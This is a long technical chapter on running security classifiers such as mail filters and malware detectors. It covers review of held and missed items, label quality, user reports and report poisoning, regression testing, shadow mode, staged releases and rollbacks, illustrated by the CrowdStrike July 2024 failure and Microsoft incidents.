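Suppose the classifier labels a file as harmless, but only 2 of 1,000 known harmless files were as unusual as this one. The file's credibility is 0.2%, so a system with a 1% limit would hold it back. The classifier's own score might not have revealed the problem, because a file unlike anything in the training data can still score near zero if it looks more harmless than malicious.

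Transcendent outperformed the leading alternatives on malware from a five-year period, according to its developers. Its measures seem less suited to choosing which apps to label. When Haque and colleagues used one of them, credibility, to select 200 apps a month from the 2012–2018 collection, F1 reached 78%, compared with 92% for Chen's method.

Rejection depends on having enough skilled people to examine the held items. Suppose the mail filter holds 2,000 messages a day, including 30 of the 50 attacks it would otherwise miss. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take almost 17 hours, occupying two people nearly full time, and 1,970 legitimate messages would arrive late. A manager might accept this to catch the 30 attacks, or might prefer to hold only messages that ask for a payment. Reports of the filter's accuracy should include the number of held messages, because any classifier looks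 better when the difficult cases are left out.

### Labels and disagreements

Like most researchers in this area, Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts in their experiment, using verdicts from VirusTotal, a service that collects the results of many antivirus programs. This made the labels better than a real team's in two respects. First, the verdicts dated from years after the apps, so antivirus companies had had time to agree, which Haque and colleagues note can take weeks for a new variant. Second, the newer collection contained only apps that more than 15 antivirus programs had flagged or that none had. It left out the apps in between, on which analysts would have disagreed. The error rates in the table are therefore what the method might achieve with nearly perfect labels on fairly clear cases.

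A real team can measure its own consistency by having two people label the same items independently, without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's score. Raw agreement is misleading when attacks are rare. If two analysts each mark 10 of 1,000 messages as malicious but have only five of them in common, they agree on 99% of the messages. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

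κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.99. Two people who each marked 1% of messages at random would agree on a fraction *p*ₑ = 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802 of them. Kappa is therefore about 0.49, much lower than the observed agreement.

A third analyst can break a tie, but the majority may still be wrong if all the analysts lack the same information. The manager of accounts payable can judge a disputed invoice better than the most senior person in the SOC. Labellers should also be able to answer "unsure". The team can leave items marked "unsure" out of the training data, but leaving out every hard case would make the next model overconfident about similar ones.

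Some disagreements over labels are about definitions. One analyst may mark aggressive sales mail as malicious because it conceals its sender, while another marks it as harmless because it steals nothing. Each applies their own definition consistently, so more careful labelling wouldn't resolve the disagreement. They need a written instruction, which could change thousands of labels and shift many legitimate senders into quarantine. Whoever approves changes to the threshold should also approve that instruction.

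### Misses that nobody reviews

The mail filter quarantines 1,450 messages a day, of which 950 are malicious, and misses another 50 malicious messages. If people label only what is in quarantine, they can correct the 500 false positives but will never see the 50 misses. The filter's recall on the labelled messages is 100%, because every attack in quarantine is one the filter caught.

The next model will have the same blind spot. If a new type of phishing mail gets past the filter nine times out of ten, the labelled examples will all come from the tenth that most resembles older attacks. The problem is worse if the team assumes that delivered mail is harmless and labels it that way for training, because each weekly retrain would then include 350 attacks labelled as harmless.

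Minnei and colleagues tested an extreme form of this problem by retraining detectors using only their own most confident predictions as labels. On Windows files, recall fell from 57% without retraining to between 51% and 52% when the model labelled 10% of the files, and to 48% when it labelled 80%. Detectors for Android apps also did worse than with no retraining. The model's labels did help when people had first labelled 1% or 2% of the items. *ADAPT* (2025), another system that learns from its own labels, reports modest gains from adding 50 human labels a month.

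The remedy for the blind spot is to have people check a random sample of delivered messages, including those the filter considers perfectly safe. Unfortunately, only one delivered message in 20,000 is an attack, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 a day would find one about every 20 days. A team can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 40 of the 50 daily misses are among the 10,000 delivered messages with the highest scores. A random 500 of these would contain two attacks on average. The reviewer could spend the other 500 checks on the remaining 988,550 messages, and the team could estimate the day's total misses as

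20*a* + 1,977*b*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of attacks found in the high-scoring and low-scoring samples. Each attack counts for as many messages as each check represents. The second sample will find an attack only about twice a year, and the estimate for that day will be absurdly high, so the team should average the results over many months. It is tempting to drop the second sample altogether, but nothing else in the process would reveal an attack that the filter confidently considers harmless.

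The base-rate fallacy applies to the reviewers too. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless message in 1,000 as malicious, 20,000 random checks will produce about 20 false reports of a miss and one real one. A second person should confirm each reported miss before it becomes a training label.

Random audits also intrude on employees' privacy, because someone reads mail that nobody had reason to suspect. An employer could limit the audit to links and attachments, or to staff who volunteer their mailboxes. However, volunteers may receive different mail from other staff, so the sample would no longer be random.

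### Reports from customers and users

Reports from people who receive mail or run websites are a cheaper way to learn about errors. Cloudflare's *Bot Feedback Loop* lets customers of its Enterprise Bot Management service report wrong bot scores. Customers state whether the error was a false positive or a miss, describe the traffic, and give the time period, the number of requests and their scores. Cloudflare analyses the reports and uses them to train the next model.

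A report also shows where each score came from. In the documentation's example, the machine-learning model produced 75 of 100 wrong scores and hand-written heuristics produced the other 25. Retraining might correct the model's 75, but somebody would have to edit the heuristics to correct the other 25.

These reports would make noisy labels, because Cloudflare asks customers to filter out correctly scored traffic but leave in anything they are uncertain about. That makes sense if Cloudflare's staff treat a report as a reason to investigate. If they used the reports directly as labels, every doubtful request would count as a known error.

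Customers can list the reports they have submitted, but the example in the documentation has no field for Cloudflare's decision, so a customer may not be able to tell whether a report was accepted, rejected or ignored. While waiting, customers can write a rule that lets the traffic through, and Cloudflare advises them to keep it as narrow as possible. A wrongly blocked visitor can't submit a report through this channel and has to persuade the website's owner to do it.

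Customers can see more of the process for email. Administrators and ordinary users can submit phishing messages, and Cloudflare's *Increased transparency for phishing email submissions* describes a page where customers can see their submissions and the outcomes. Cloudflare reviews the submissions and decides whether to reclassify them. It has since renamed the process because "reclassification" implied more than the process did. Cloudflare's *Reclassifications to Submissions* explains that a submission helps tune the filter for later variants of a campaign but doesn't change the original verdict on the message. Keeping that verdict is good practice because it preserves evidence of what the filter did at the time.

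### Reports that attackers write

Anyone who can report a classifier's errors can also file false reports. An attacker with accounts protected by the filter can report phishing messages as wrongly blocked, hoping the next model will let similar ones through. A dishonest business can report a competitor's newsletters as phishing. Honest users cause a milder version of this problem if they report mail that merely annoys them.

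The most important safeguard is to treat reports as requests for review and have a person or a separate check decide on the label. When there are many thousands of reports, a team has to choose which ones to review, and simple counting would favour whoever sends the most. Suppose 300 employees each report a campaign as phishing, while an attacker uses 200 accounts to report it as legitimate 50 times each. If every report counts, the attacker wins by 10,000 to 300. If each account counts once, the employees win by 300 to 200. But if the employees all work for the same company and the attacker's accounts appear to belong to 200 different ones, counting each organisation once would let the attacker win by 200 to 1. No counting rule works in every case, so a campaign that attracts many contradictory reports should go to a person.

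A team can also give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were right. An attacker could build a good record with accurate reports before submitting false ones, so even a trusted reporter's influence needs a limit. To check the effect of the week's user reports, the team can train the candidate with and without them and compare the two versions on messages that trusted reviewers have labelled. If the reports make the filter more lenient towards one kind of message, someone should read those reports before the candidate goes any further.

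An attacker can exploit active learning without submitting false reports. For example, sending several hundred nearly identical messages that the filter classifies with low confidence could use up a budget of 200 labels and keep analysts from seeing anything else. Grouping similar messages and labelling only a few from each group makes this attack less effective.

Training data can also go wrong without an attacker. Chen and colleagues note that DroidEvolver, an earlier system that labelled new Android apps automatically, quickly "poisoned" itself with its own mistakes.

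### Checking the data and training the model

Before training starts, a person should see how many of the new labels came from analysts, user reports, audits and the model itself, and how these proportions differ from last time. If user reports usually supply 5% of the new labels and now supply 40%, this needs an explanation. A program can also search for items that have identical features but opposite labels. Either one of the labels is wrong or the features can't distinguish the two items, in which case more labels of the same kind won't help.

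The team also decides how much old data to keep. Minnei and colleagues kept everything, but suggest a long-running system could discard the oldest items so that they don't outnumber the recent ones. This saves time and helps the model adapt, but the model may then miss an old attack that comes back.

Chen and colleagues found that their detector did better when they continued training the existing model than when they started from scratch, perhaps because continued training gave more weight to the newest apps. But it also makes the effects of bad labels harder to remove. If a team discovers in June that attackers corrupted some of the reports in March, deleting those reports isn't enough, because every model since then has built on one they influenced. The team would have to go back to a model from before March and retrain from there, so it needs to keep old models and the data that produced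 them. After retraining, the team tests the new model and may recheck the labels if it does poorly.

### Recording what feedback changed

The accounts manager who reports 12 wrongly quarantined invoices will want to know what happened to the report. An auditor may ask the opposite question and want to know why the filter suddenly became more lenient towards invoices. Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023), in *FeedbackLogs*, designed a form that could answer both. It begins with the data, model and measurements before anyone asks for feedback. Each record then covers whom the team consulted and why, what information it showed them, what they said, which changes the team considered, and what effect each change had. A final summary describes the system afterwards. For the invoices, a record might look like this:

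| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who and why | Manager of accounts payable, after 12 supplier invoices went to quarantine |
| Information shown | The 12 messages and the filter's verdicts |
| Feedback | All 12 are genuine; the suppliers have moved to the same invoicing service |
| Change considered and rejected | An exception for the service, because fraudsters can open accounts there too |
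| Change considered and chosen | Adding 300 confirmed invoices from the service to the training data |
| Effect | Of 40 later invoices, the current model blocks nine and the candidate one; recall is unchanged |

The last row uses later invoices because the candidate might have memorised the ones in its training data. The record includes the rejected exception so that anyone who considers proposing it again will know the objection.

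Barker and colleagues recommend testing changes one at a time where possible, so that the log shows which one made the difference. A single change may not be enough, however. In their demonstration, an image-recognition model had to classify at least 50% of a set of difficult pictures correctly and started at 34%. No single change raised it to 50%, but two together raised it to 55%.

Barker and colleagues also interviewed three practitioners, who expected one person to be responsible for each log. Two thought this person might find it a nuisance to chase colleagues for contributions. Practitioners also supplied example logs for an asthma chatbot, a streaming service and a sexual-health service, but none for a security classifier. Barker and colleagues suggest letting as many people as possible within the organisation read a log and as few as possible edit it. Letting many people read a mail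 filter's log conflicts with the need for secrecy, but the accounts manager could be allowed to see just the record about the invoices.

A feedback log doesn't record who labelled each of the 300 invoices. *Designing Classifact* (Waisvisz, 2026) describes a labelling platform, meant for people without technical training, that can do this. Classifact lets data scientists, subject experts, labellers and data protection officers work on the same task, with different access for each role and an audit trail of their activity. An organisation can run it on its own computers, which would matter for a task that involves employees' email. If the audit trail identified each label and the feedback log identified the batches of labels in each model, the team could trace a wrongly blocked invoice from the accounts manager's complaint to the model that corrected the error. The team could also find every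 model trained on labels from someone who later proved unreliable.

In a pilot, people without specialist skills set up and ran labelling tasks. In a comparison on the same task, Classifact users produced more labels and needed less setup time than users of Labelbox, a commercial product. Waisvisz cautions that the conditions differed and that this was not a controlled experiment. She leaves the quality of the labels and their effect on models for later evaluation. A faster platform would not help the mail filter if its users labelled invoices carelessly.

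## Testing a new model, releasing it in stages and withdrawing it

Suppose a candidate model for the mail filter has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 0.08%, while the current model has 95% and 0.05%. On a day with 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of them malicious, the candidate would catch 970 attacks instead of 950. It would also block about 800 legitimate messages instead of 500. Its false-positive rate is above the pre-approved limit of 0.055%, so people have to decide whether to release it.

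By the same reasoning as in the earlier dispute over the quarantine threshold, the candidate pays only if

20*m* > 300*b*

that is, if a missed attack costs more than about 15 times as much as a wrongly blocked message. If the chief operating officer has already set the ratio at 15, the candidate breaks even and the approvers have to look behind the totals.

The totals mix the effect of a new model with the effect of a more aggressive threshold. Suppose the team raises the candidate's threshold until its false-positive rate matches the current model's 0.05%, and its recall is then 96%. The new model by itself catches ten more attacks a day and blocks no more legitimate mail than before. Lowering the threshold again catches another ten attacks but accounts for all 300 extra blocked messages, or 30 for each attack, which is too many at a ratio of 15. The approvers should accept the model and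 reject the lower threshold. They could not have worked this out from the original proposal, so a team should compare two models at the same false-positive rate as well as at the proposed settings.

### What the approvers should receive

A short file could give the approvers most of what they need:

| Item | Entry for this candidate |
|---|---|
| Reason for the change | A new kind of invoice fraud gets past the current model |
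| Test on later mail | Recall and false-positive rate on the two weeks after the newest training message, at both thresholds |
| Results by group | At the proposed threshold, 0.35% of small suppliers' legitimate mail blocked, up from 0.05%; no change for other senders |
| New misses | 25 a day, mostly fake payroll notices |
| Examples | 20 random messages from each kind of disagreement between the models |
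| Known gaps | Little Polish mail in the training data; no test at the end of a quarter |
| Rollback plan | The version to restore, who can order it, how long it takes and what happens to held mail |

The test should use messages that arrived after the newest one in the training data. If the team shuffles a year's mail and sets a fifth of it aside for testing, the candidate will have trained on messages from the same campaigns that appear in the test. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) report results in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that show how much difference this can make. They divided one of their collections, TESSERACT, which holds more than 230,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, into three-month periods and retrained a detector after each period on everything up to that point. Its average recall was 92% on held-out apps from periods it had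 already trained on, which is the figure a team would have got from a careless test, but 71% when the test covered the latest period and all the later ones. Some of those later apps appeared years after the training data, so a filter that the team retrains weekly should lose much less recall.

Results by group matter because an average can hide harm to one group. Suppose small suppliers send a tenth of the legitimate mail. If the candidate treats everyone else's mail as before, its 300 extra false positives all fall on these suppliers, who lose 350 messages a day instead of 50. The manager of accounts payable would want to know this, and the lawyers might too. But a team that checks 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two to look worse by chance. A bad result for one small group is therefore a reason to test more of that group's mail before rejecting the model.

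The list of known gaps should include the kinds of items that are scarce in the training data. Cloudflare described such a gap in a Japanese-language post about its bot model. To teach the model what human traffic looked like, its engineers relied heavily on visitors who had solved a CAPTCHA or a similar browser test. Many mobile apps can't display these tests, so their traffic rarely entered the training data, although mobile devices produced more than 54% of all traffic on the network. For some of one customer's mobile traffic, the false-positive rate was between 28.7% and 40.7%. It fell to nearly zero after the engineers added verified app traffic to the training data. Cloudflare chose this case to advertise the improvement, and other customers may have seen smaller gains. A customer who had known about the gap beforehand could have exempted its app from blocking.

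A program should pick the example messages at random. An engineer who wants the candidate approved will naturally remember the clever catches.

### New misses

The candidate's gain of 20 attacks a day could be the difference between 45 new catches and 25 new misses:

| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model catches** | 925 | 25 |
| **Current model misses** | 45 | 5 |

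If the new misses are payroll frauds and the new catches are mostly crude parcel scams, the candidate could have higher recall and still leave the organisation less safe. This happens when the average new miss does more than 1.8 times (45/25) the harm that the average new catch would have done, even without counting the blocked mail. Staff may also have stopped looking out for an attack that the filter used to catch.

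Research papers call an item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

(items the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all items)

For the malicious mail, this is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. Another measure, *backward compatibility*, is the share of the old model's correct decisions that the new model also gets right, here 925/950, or 97.4%. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) cites earlier work that introduced this measure because changes in a model's behaviour can make the people who work with it less productive. A SOC analyst who has learned which alerts to doubt has to learn this again after an update. The explanations for a model's verdicts can also change when the verdicts don't, and according to the same paper, only one existing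 measure covers this.

Recall and accuracy cannot replace these measures. As Ghiani and colleagues point out, the change in accuracy is the new correct decisions minus the new errors, so two candidates with the same accuracy may have very different numbers of new errors. To count new errors, a team has to run the old and new models on the same items and compare their verdicts one by one.

New misses were common in their experiments. On a collection of 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, they updated a small neural network every three months using only the newest apps. On average, an update turned 3.2% of the malicious apps into new misses. Training on all the data so far reduced this to 1.2%, which is a good argument for keeping old data. The worst results were around 6% for a simple linear model and 7% for a larger network that read the apps' code. At 3.2%, the mail filter would have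 32 new misses a day, so the 25 in the example are plausible, although weekly updates may change a mail filter less than quarterly updates change an app detector.

The same updates newly misclassified about 0.5% of harmless apps, which the researchers describe as significantly lower. That rate would be far too high for the mail filter, where it would mean about 5,000 legitimate messages newly misclassified a day. A reviewer should ask for the number of new false positives as well as the rate.

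#### Reducing new misses

Ghiani and colleagues also tried to prevent new misses by penalising disagreement with the old model during training. For each training item, the penalty is proportional to

(α + β × *k*) × *D*

where *D* is half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, and *k* is 1 if the old model was right about the item and 0 if it was wrong. They set α to 1 and β to 0.5. Disagreement therefore counts one and a half times as much on items that the old model got right, but it still counts on items that the old model got wrong. This discourages the new model from correcting old mistakes and may explain what the method cost.

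On the 2017–2019 apps, the penalty cut new misses from 3.2% to 1.1% and barely changed recall. On TESSERACT, it cut new misses from 2.9% to 1.8%, but recall fell from 84.9% to 81.3%. If the mail filter behaved the same way, the team would avoid about 12 new misses in an update but miss 36 more attacks a day overall. The penalty also produced fewer false positives, so it may still be worth using, but the approvers should decide that rather than leave it to an engineer as a technical setting.

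Antivirus programs can still recognise exact copies of old malware by their signatures, a kind of fingerprint, so some new misses would do no harm. But attackers can get round a signature with a small alteration. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which an update makes a model easier to fool with manipulated inputs. A candidate might still catch last year's fake invoice but miss a version with two sentences reworded, which the old model would have caught. The team could keep a collection of attacks that have cost the organisation money, alter them in several ways, and reject any candidate that misses too many of the altered versions.

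Changes meant only to make a model cheaper to run can also cause new errors. A pilot test of *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, covered a retrained model, a smaller model and a compressed one on a fixed set of test items. The tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under the developers' rules. Compression by storing the weights less precisely accounted for only one of the 16. The classifiers were not security tools, and a different threshold would have changed the count. Still, a vendor that describes a smaller model as identical to the original except for its speed should have to show that the two models' outputs match.

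### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the team runs the candidate model on live mail alongside the current model and records the candidate's verdicts, but only the current model determines what happens to each message. This shows how the candidate performs on today's mail, which tests on stored mail can't do.

Cloudflare says its engineers compare a new bot model with the current one on stored data for different browsers, operating systems and devices. If the new model is better on most of the test sets, they consider moving on to customers' traffic, where they always start in shadow mode. "Most" is a weak standard, since the new model may do harm in the cases covered by the remaining sets. In shadow mode, the engineers check the results again by type of bot, device, browser, operating system and customer.

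Since both models judge the same messages, people need to check only those on which they disagree. Suppose the candidate would block 450 legitimate messages that the current model delivers, and deliver 150 that it blocks. Adding the 45 new catches and 25 new misses makes 670 disagreements a day. At 30 seconds each, one person could check them all in under six hours. A single day would also show beyond reasonable doubt that the candidate blocks more legitimate mail, because the difference of 300 is about 12 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. (This assumes independent errors. If one newsletter accounts for 200 of the 450, the day shows much less about ordinary mail.)

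Checking disagreements will not reveal the five attacks that both models miss, so the random audits described earlier are still necessary. Shadow mode also reveals little about how people will react to the candidate, because its verdicts have no effect. Nobody complains about an invoice it would have blocked, and attackers don't change their methods. The team can't observe these reactions, or learn how many more messages staff will ask the help desk to release, until the candidate starts making real decisions.

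### Staged release

In a staged release, the team applies the candidate's classifications to a small share of the mail and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the approvers allow a trial at the lower threshold after all, because they doubt the estimates. The candidate filters a random 1% of the mail, and the team compares the results with another 1% filtered by the current model. Each group receives 10,000 messages a day, so the team should expect about eight false positives a day in the candidate's group and five in the other.

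Small counts like these fluctuate a lot. After *t* days the expected difference is 3*t*, and its standard error is roughly √(13*t*), the square root of the total number of false positives. The difference reaches two standard errors when

3*t* / √(13*t*) = 2

which gives *t* ≈ 5.8 days. Even then, the trial has only about an even chance of showing a difference that large, because the actual count is as likely to fall below the expected one as above it. For an 80% chance, the team would have to wait nearly 12 days. With 10% of the mail in each group, the same calculations give about 14 hours and 28 hours.

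Confirming that the candidate catches more attacks would take much longer. Each 1% group receives about ten attacks a day. The current model misses one every two days, and the candidate misses about one every three. The difference would take about 11 weeks to reach two standard errors, even if the team knew about every miss. By then, the weekly retrains would have replaced the candidate many times over.

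A small group may also contain none of the people a change harms. For example, the candidate might block every message it receives from one supplier, who sends the organisation 30 a day. If 1% of messages go to the candidate, the chance that it receives none of those 30 on a given day is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, and the chance that it receives none from this supplier in a six-day trial is 16%. Even if it blocks one message, a single lost invoice may not be enough for anyone to recognise a pattern.

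A trial on a small group quickly reveals gross faults. If the candidate blocked everything, the 1% group would lose more than 400 legitimate messages in the first hour, and a program could stop the trial within minutes. A candidate with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly block about 100 messages a day in the group, and a person checking the quarantine would notice the same morning. A team can therefore use stored mail and shadow mode to estimate error rates, and the first stage of a release to find crashes, mass blocking and conflicts with other software.

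#### Waiting times and stop rules

Each stage should last long enough for the harm it might reveal to appear. A crash shows up within minutes, but a complaint about a missing invoice may take a week because the supplier first has to notice the missing payment. If accounts payable receives most of its important mail at the end of the month, a release that finishes by the 20th has not been tested on the hardest case. However, longer stages also let more attacks through. With the higher threshold, the candidate catches ten more attacks a day, so six days at 1% let through about 59 attacks that a full release would have caught.

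The team should write down its stop rules before the release starts, because people who have worked on a model for months find reasons to ignore a bad first day. For the 1% trial, the program might stop the candidate if it blocks more than 40 messages in a day. The expected number is about 18 (ten attacks and eight legitimate messages), so chance alone would almost never trigger the rule. A real phishing campaign might trigger it, but then the number of blocked messages would also rise in the comparison group, and a person could restart the trial.

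If the team checks the results every day and acts the first time the difference passes two standard errors, it will find false differences more often than the usual 5% of the time. This is tolerable for a rule that stops the candidate, because a needless pause does little harm. But the team should wait until the date it fixed in advance before deciding to go ahead.

The vendor also has to choose which customers get a new model first. Cloudflare starts with customers on its free plan, then moves to a paid plan and to volunteers for beta tests. Existing customers can then choose whether to upgrade, while new ones get the latest model by default. The traffic of the highest-paying customers may differ from that of free users. For example, small personal websites are unlikely to include an equivalent of a bank's mobile app. The bot model's feature file that failed in November 2025 reached the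 whole network without these stages, so a careful process for releasing models does not protect customers from failures in other parts of a classifier.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Its sensor works inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file of new detection content, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. The company withdrew the file at 05:27.

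The file contained behavioural rules written by detection engineers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) distinguishes these rules from the sensor's machine-learning models, which reach customers only in new versions of the software. CrowdStrike released those versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release the rules in stages or let customers delay them. Customers who had stayed one version behind still received the file if their version was 7.11 or later.

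The error had been in place for months. Version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024, introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs communicate with each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. A rule that used the 21st input would make the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list.

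No test caught the mismatch because no test rule checked the value of the 21st input. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard, which accepts any value, as the condition for that input. A stress test on 5 March went well, and CrowdStrike released one rule of the new type that day and three more in April. All four had wildcards in the same position, and all worked. On 19 July, engineers released two more rules, one of which set a condition other than a wildcard for the 21st input. The program that checked rules before release was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, so it passed both.

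CrowdStrike said it had trusted the new rules because of the test in March, the checking program and the earlier successful releases. None of these was independent evidence about the 21st input. The four earlier successes involved wildcards, so they were not evidence about a rule without one. A track record counts only for changes that use the same parts of the system. A person reviewing the new rule would probably have approved it too, since it was valid according to the definition. Few reviewers would have thought to ask whether any earlier rule had used all the inputs.

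A trial on ten ordinary computers would have been enough to reveal the fault, which did not depend on rare software or an unusual customer. All ten would have crashed, and the release would have stopped there without any need for statistical analysis.

Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected computers that came online later, but it did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reported that by the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level the week before the update, within the normal weekly variation of about 1%. For a classifier with kernel access, a fast rollback is a poor substitute for releasing first to a small group of computers.

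CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests with a real condition for every input. It also began testing each new rule before release and sending rules out in stages, waiting between stages to collect data. It listed a sudden rise in false positives, which the July failure had not involved, as one reason to stop a release. Customers can now choose where and when to install new rules and subscribe to notes about their contents. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

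### Withdrawing a model

A mail model rarely crashes anything, so its faults can take longer to recognise. The Exchange Online incident mentioned earlier, in which a machine-learning model marked Gmail messages as spam, began on 25 April 2025. Microsoft said the model misclassified legitimate messages because they were too similar to those in spam attacks. According to Digitpatrox, a technology news site, Microsoft reported on 1 May that it had returned to the previous working version, more than six days after the trouble began. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that the messages went to quarantine, while Digitpatrox reports that they went to the junk folder, where recipients can find them more easily.

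A similar error had ended the day before. From 22 to 24 April, a machine-learning model marked legitimate mail from Adobe as spam, again because it resembled real spam, as TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports. Gmail and Adobe are well-known senders, so if Microsoft compared results by sender, it should have found either fault quickly. Restoring an old version of a hosted model can take minutes, so most of the six days in the Gmail case probably went on noticing the problem, finding its cause and deciding to give up any improvements in the newer model.

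Restoring the old model does not undo the decisions that the new one has already made about messages. In 2024, a fault in Exchange Online caused it to quarantine emails containing images as malware. Microsoft said it had unblocked and redelivered more than 99% of them, according to SC Media. In the February 2026 incident, IBTimes UK reported that only some of the quarantined messages had reached their recipients by 11 February, and Microsoft finished releasing the rest the next day.

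Recipients can't recover mail that the system has rejected. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* describes a 2026 fault in which a change to Microsoft's spam rules made its servers bounce legitimate messages to Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses. Microsoft rolled the change back, but only the senders still had the messages, and a sender who overlooked the bounce notice would not know to try again. The reports call the change an update to spam-enforcement rules and do not attribute it to a model. The fault still suggests that a new model should quarantine suspicious mail during its staged release and never reject it, even if the current model is allowed to reject mail.

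#### Ordering a rollback

Reversing a release should be easier than continuing it. A program can halt the candidate when a stop rule applies, and anyone with rollback power under the earlier scheme, such as the SOC analyst on duty, can roll it back without waiting for the approvers. Only the approvers should be able to put the candidate back into use, after its author has explained the fault and what has changed since.

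The team has to prepare for a rollback before the release. It needs to keep the complete old version, including its features, threshold and rules. It should also practise the rollback on a small share of the mail, measure how long it takes and check that the controls work when the filter fails.

A rollback also brings back the old model's mistakes. In the example, the organisation would again catch the 25 attacks a day that only the old model caught, but it would miss the 45 that only the candidate caught. If many of the 45 belong to one campaign, a temporary rule could block it while engineers repair the candidate. The old model may also share the fault, for instance if both models learned from the same bad labels. Someone should therefore test it on the messages that caused the complaint before declaring the problem solved.

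### Release rules for security vendors

Microsoft runs a programme called the Microsoft Virus Initiative for companies that make antivirus software for Windows. Version 3.0 of the programme took effect on 1 April 2025. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that members must now release security updates gradually to successive groups of devices (deployment rings), monitor the effects, and test their plans for responding to incidents. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new standards.

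Vendors must meet the requirements to keep the right to sign antivirus drivers for Windows, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). David Weston, the Microsoft vice-president who leads the work, said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a vendor that can't meet them can't be a partner. He told CRN in another interview that dozens of vendors had complied and some were taking longer. He also said each ring needs the right mix of devices so that a vendor doesn't make false assumptions about location or hardware. Similarly, a mail filter's test group needs the right mix of senders.

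These rules are a response to the failure of July 2024 and seem to deal better with crashes than with wrong verdicts. WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR*, one vendor's account of how it complies, describes four release channels, from internal tests to a small group of customers and then to everyone. A package that fails a test can't move to the next channel, and a computer returns to its old version if an upgrade fails. The conditions for release cover stability, performance, start-up time and compatibility with Windows, but they set no limit on false positives or new misses. An update that wrongly blocked a common accounting program could therefore meet all of them. WatchGuard may well test for these errors elsewhere.

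Microsoft is also moving antivirus software out of the kernel, and released a first private preview of the necessary tools in mid-2025. A fault in an antivirus program would then stop that program but leave Windows running. This would have made the CrowdStrike failure much less serious, but it wouldn't prevent an antivirus program from wrongly quarantining software that employees need, such as a payroll program.

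Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes two release processes for its antivirus product. Monthly software updates spend weeks in testing and then go through rings, starting with the company's own employees, and Microsoft watches for false positives in each ring. Updates to detection logic can come several times a day, too often for that process, so they go through a faster one that also starts with internal devices. Microsoft keeps these updates out of the kernel to limit the damage they can do. It says it can correct errors through the cloud within minutes, presumably counted from when someone notices them.

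Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Microsoft requires members of its programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement and pass an independent laboratory's test every year. A yearly test is a useful check on the product, but it can't cover updates that come several times a day. The programme also applies only to antivirus software on Windows, so it doesn't bind vendors of mail filters or bot detectors.

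#### What customers can do with the choice

Customers of Microsoft's antivirus product can build their own rings, delay the daily updates on critical servers and return to an earlier version. Microsoft suggests putting less valuable machines in the early rings and more valuable ones in later rings. It also advises caution before rolling back a large group of devices, since a hasty rollback is also a change that reaches all those devices at once.

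Delaying updates protects the critical servers from bad ones but exposes the servers to new attacks for longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a day's delay raises the chance of a successful attack on a server by 1 in 100,000, and that 1 in 10,000 daily updates would take the server down for an hour. The delay is then worthwhile only if a successful attack does less harm than ten hours of downtime, and most successful attacks on an important server do far more. On these figures, waiting one or two hours would be wiser than waiting a day, because a fault like CrowdStrike's would show up in that time.

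Delaying an update also protects customers only if someone else installs it first. If every customer waited a day, they would all encounter any fault on the second day. A vendor that lets customers delay updates therefore needs volunteers or its own machines for the early stages, and the volunteers should resemble the customers who wait.

A small customer can't measure a vendor's false-positive rate, because an organisation with 200 computers might see one false alarm a month from either the old version or the new one. But it can install an update on three of its computers and check that the payroll program starts, the label printer works and last month's invoices still open.

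## Measuring whether human review catches bad changes

Approvals and incidents are the easiest things to count when judging a review process. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, counted both for more than a million changes that firms made to their live computer systems in 2019. It published the results on 5 February 2021, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (2021). The main sample had 23 firms: eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers.

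| Type of change | Number of changes | Incidents they caused | Average incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1,000,000 | About 13,800 | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 2,600 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | Not stated | 1.5% |

The totals don't match exactly. About 13,800 incidents in a million changes would be a rate of 1.4%, and an annex gives the number of incidents as nearly 20,000. The figures may cover slightly different groups of firms, since four additional firms supplied full logs.

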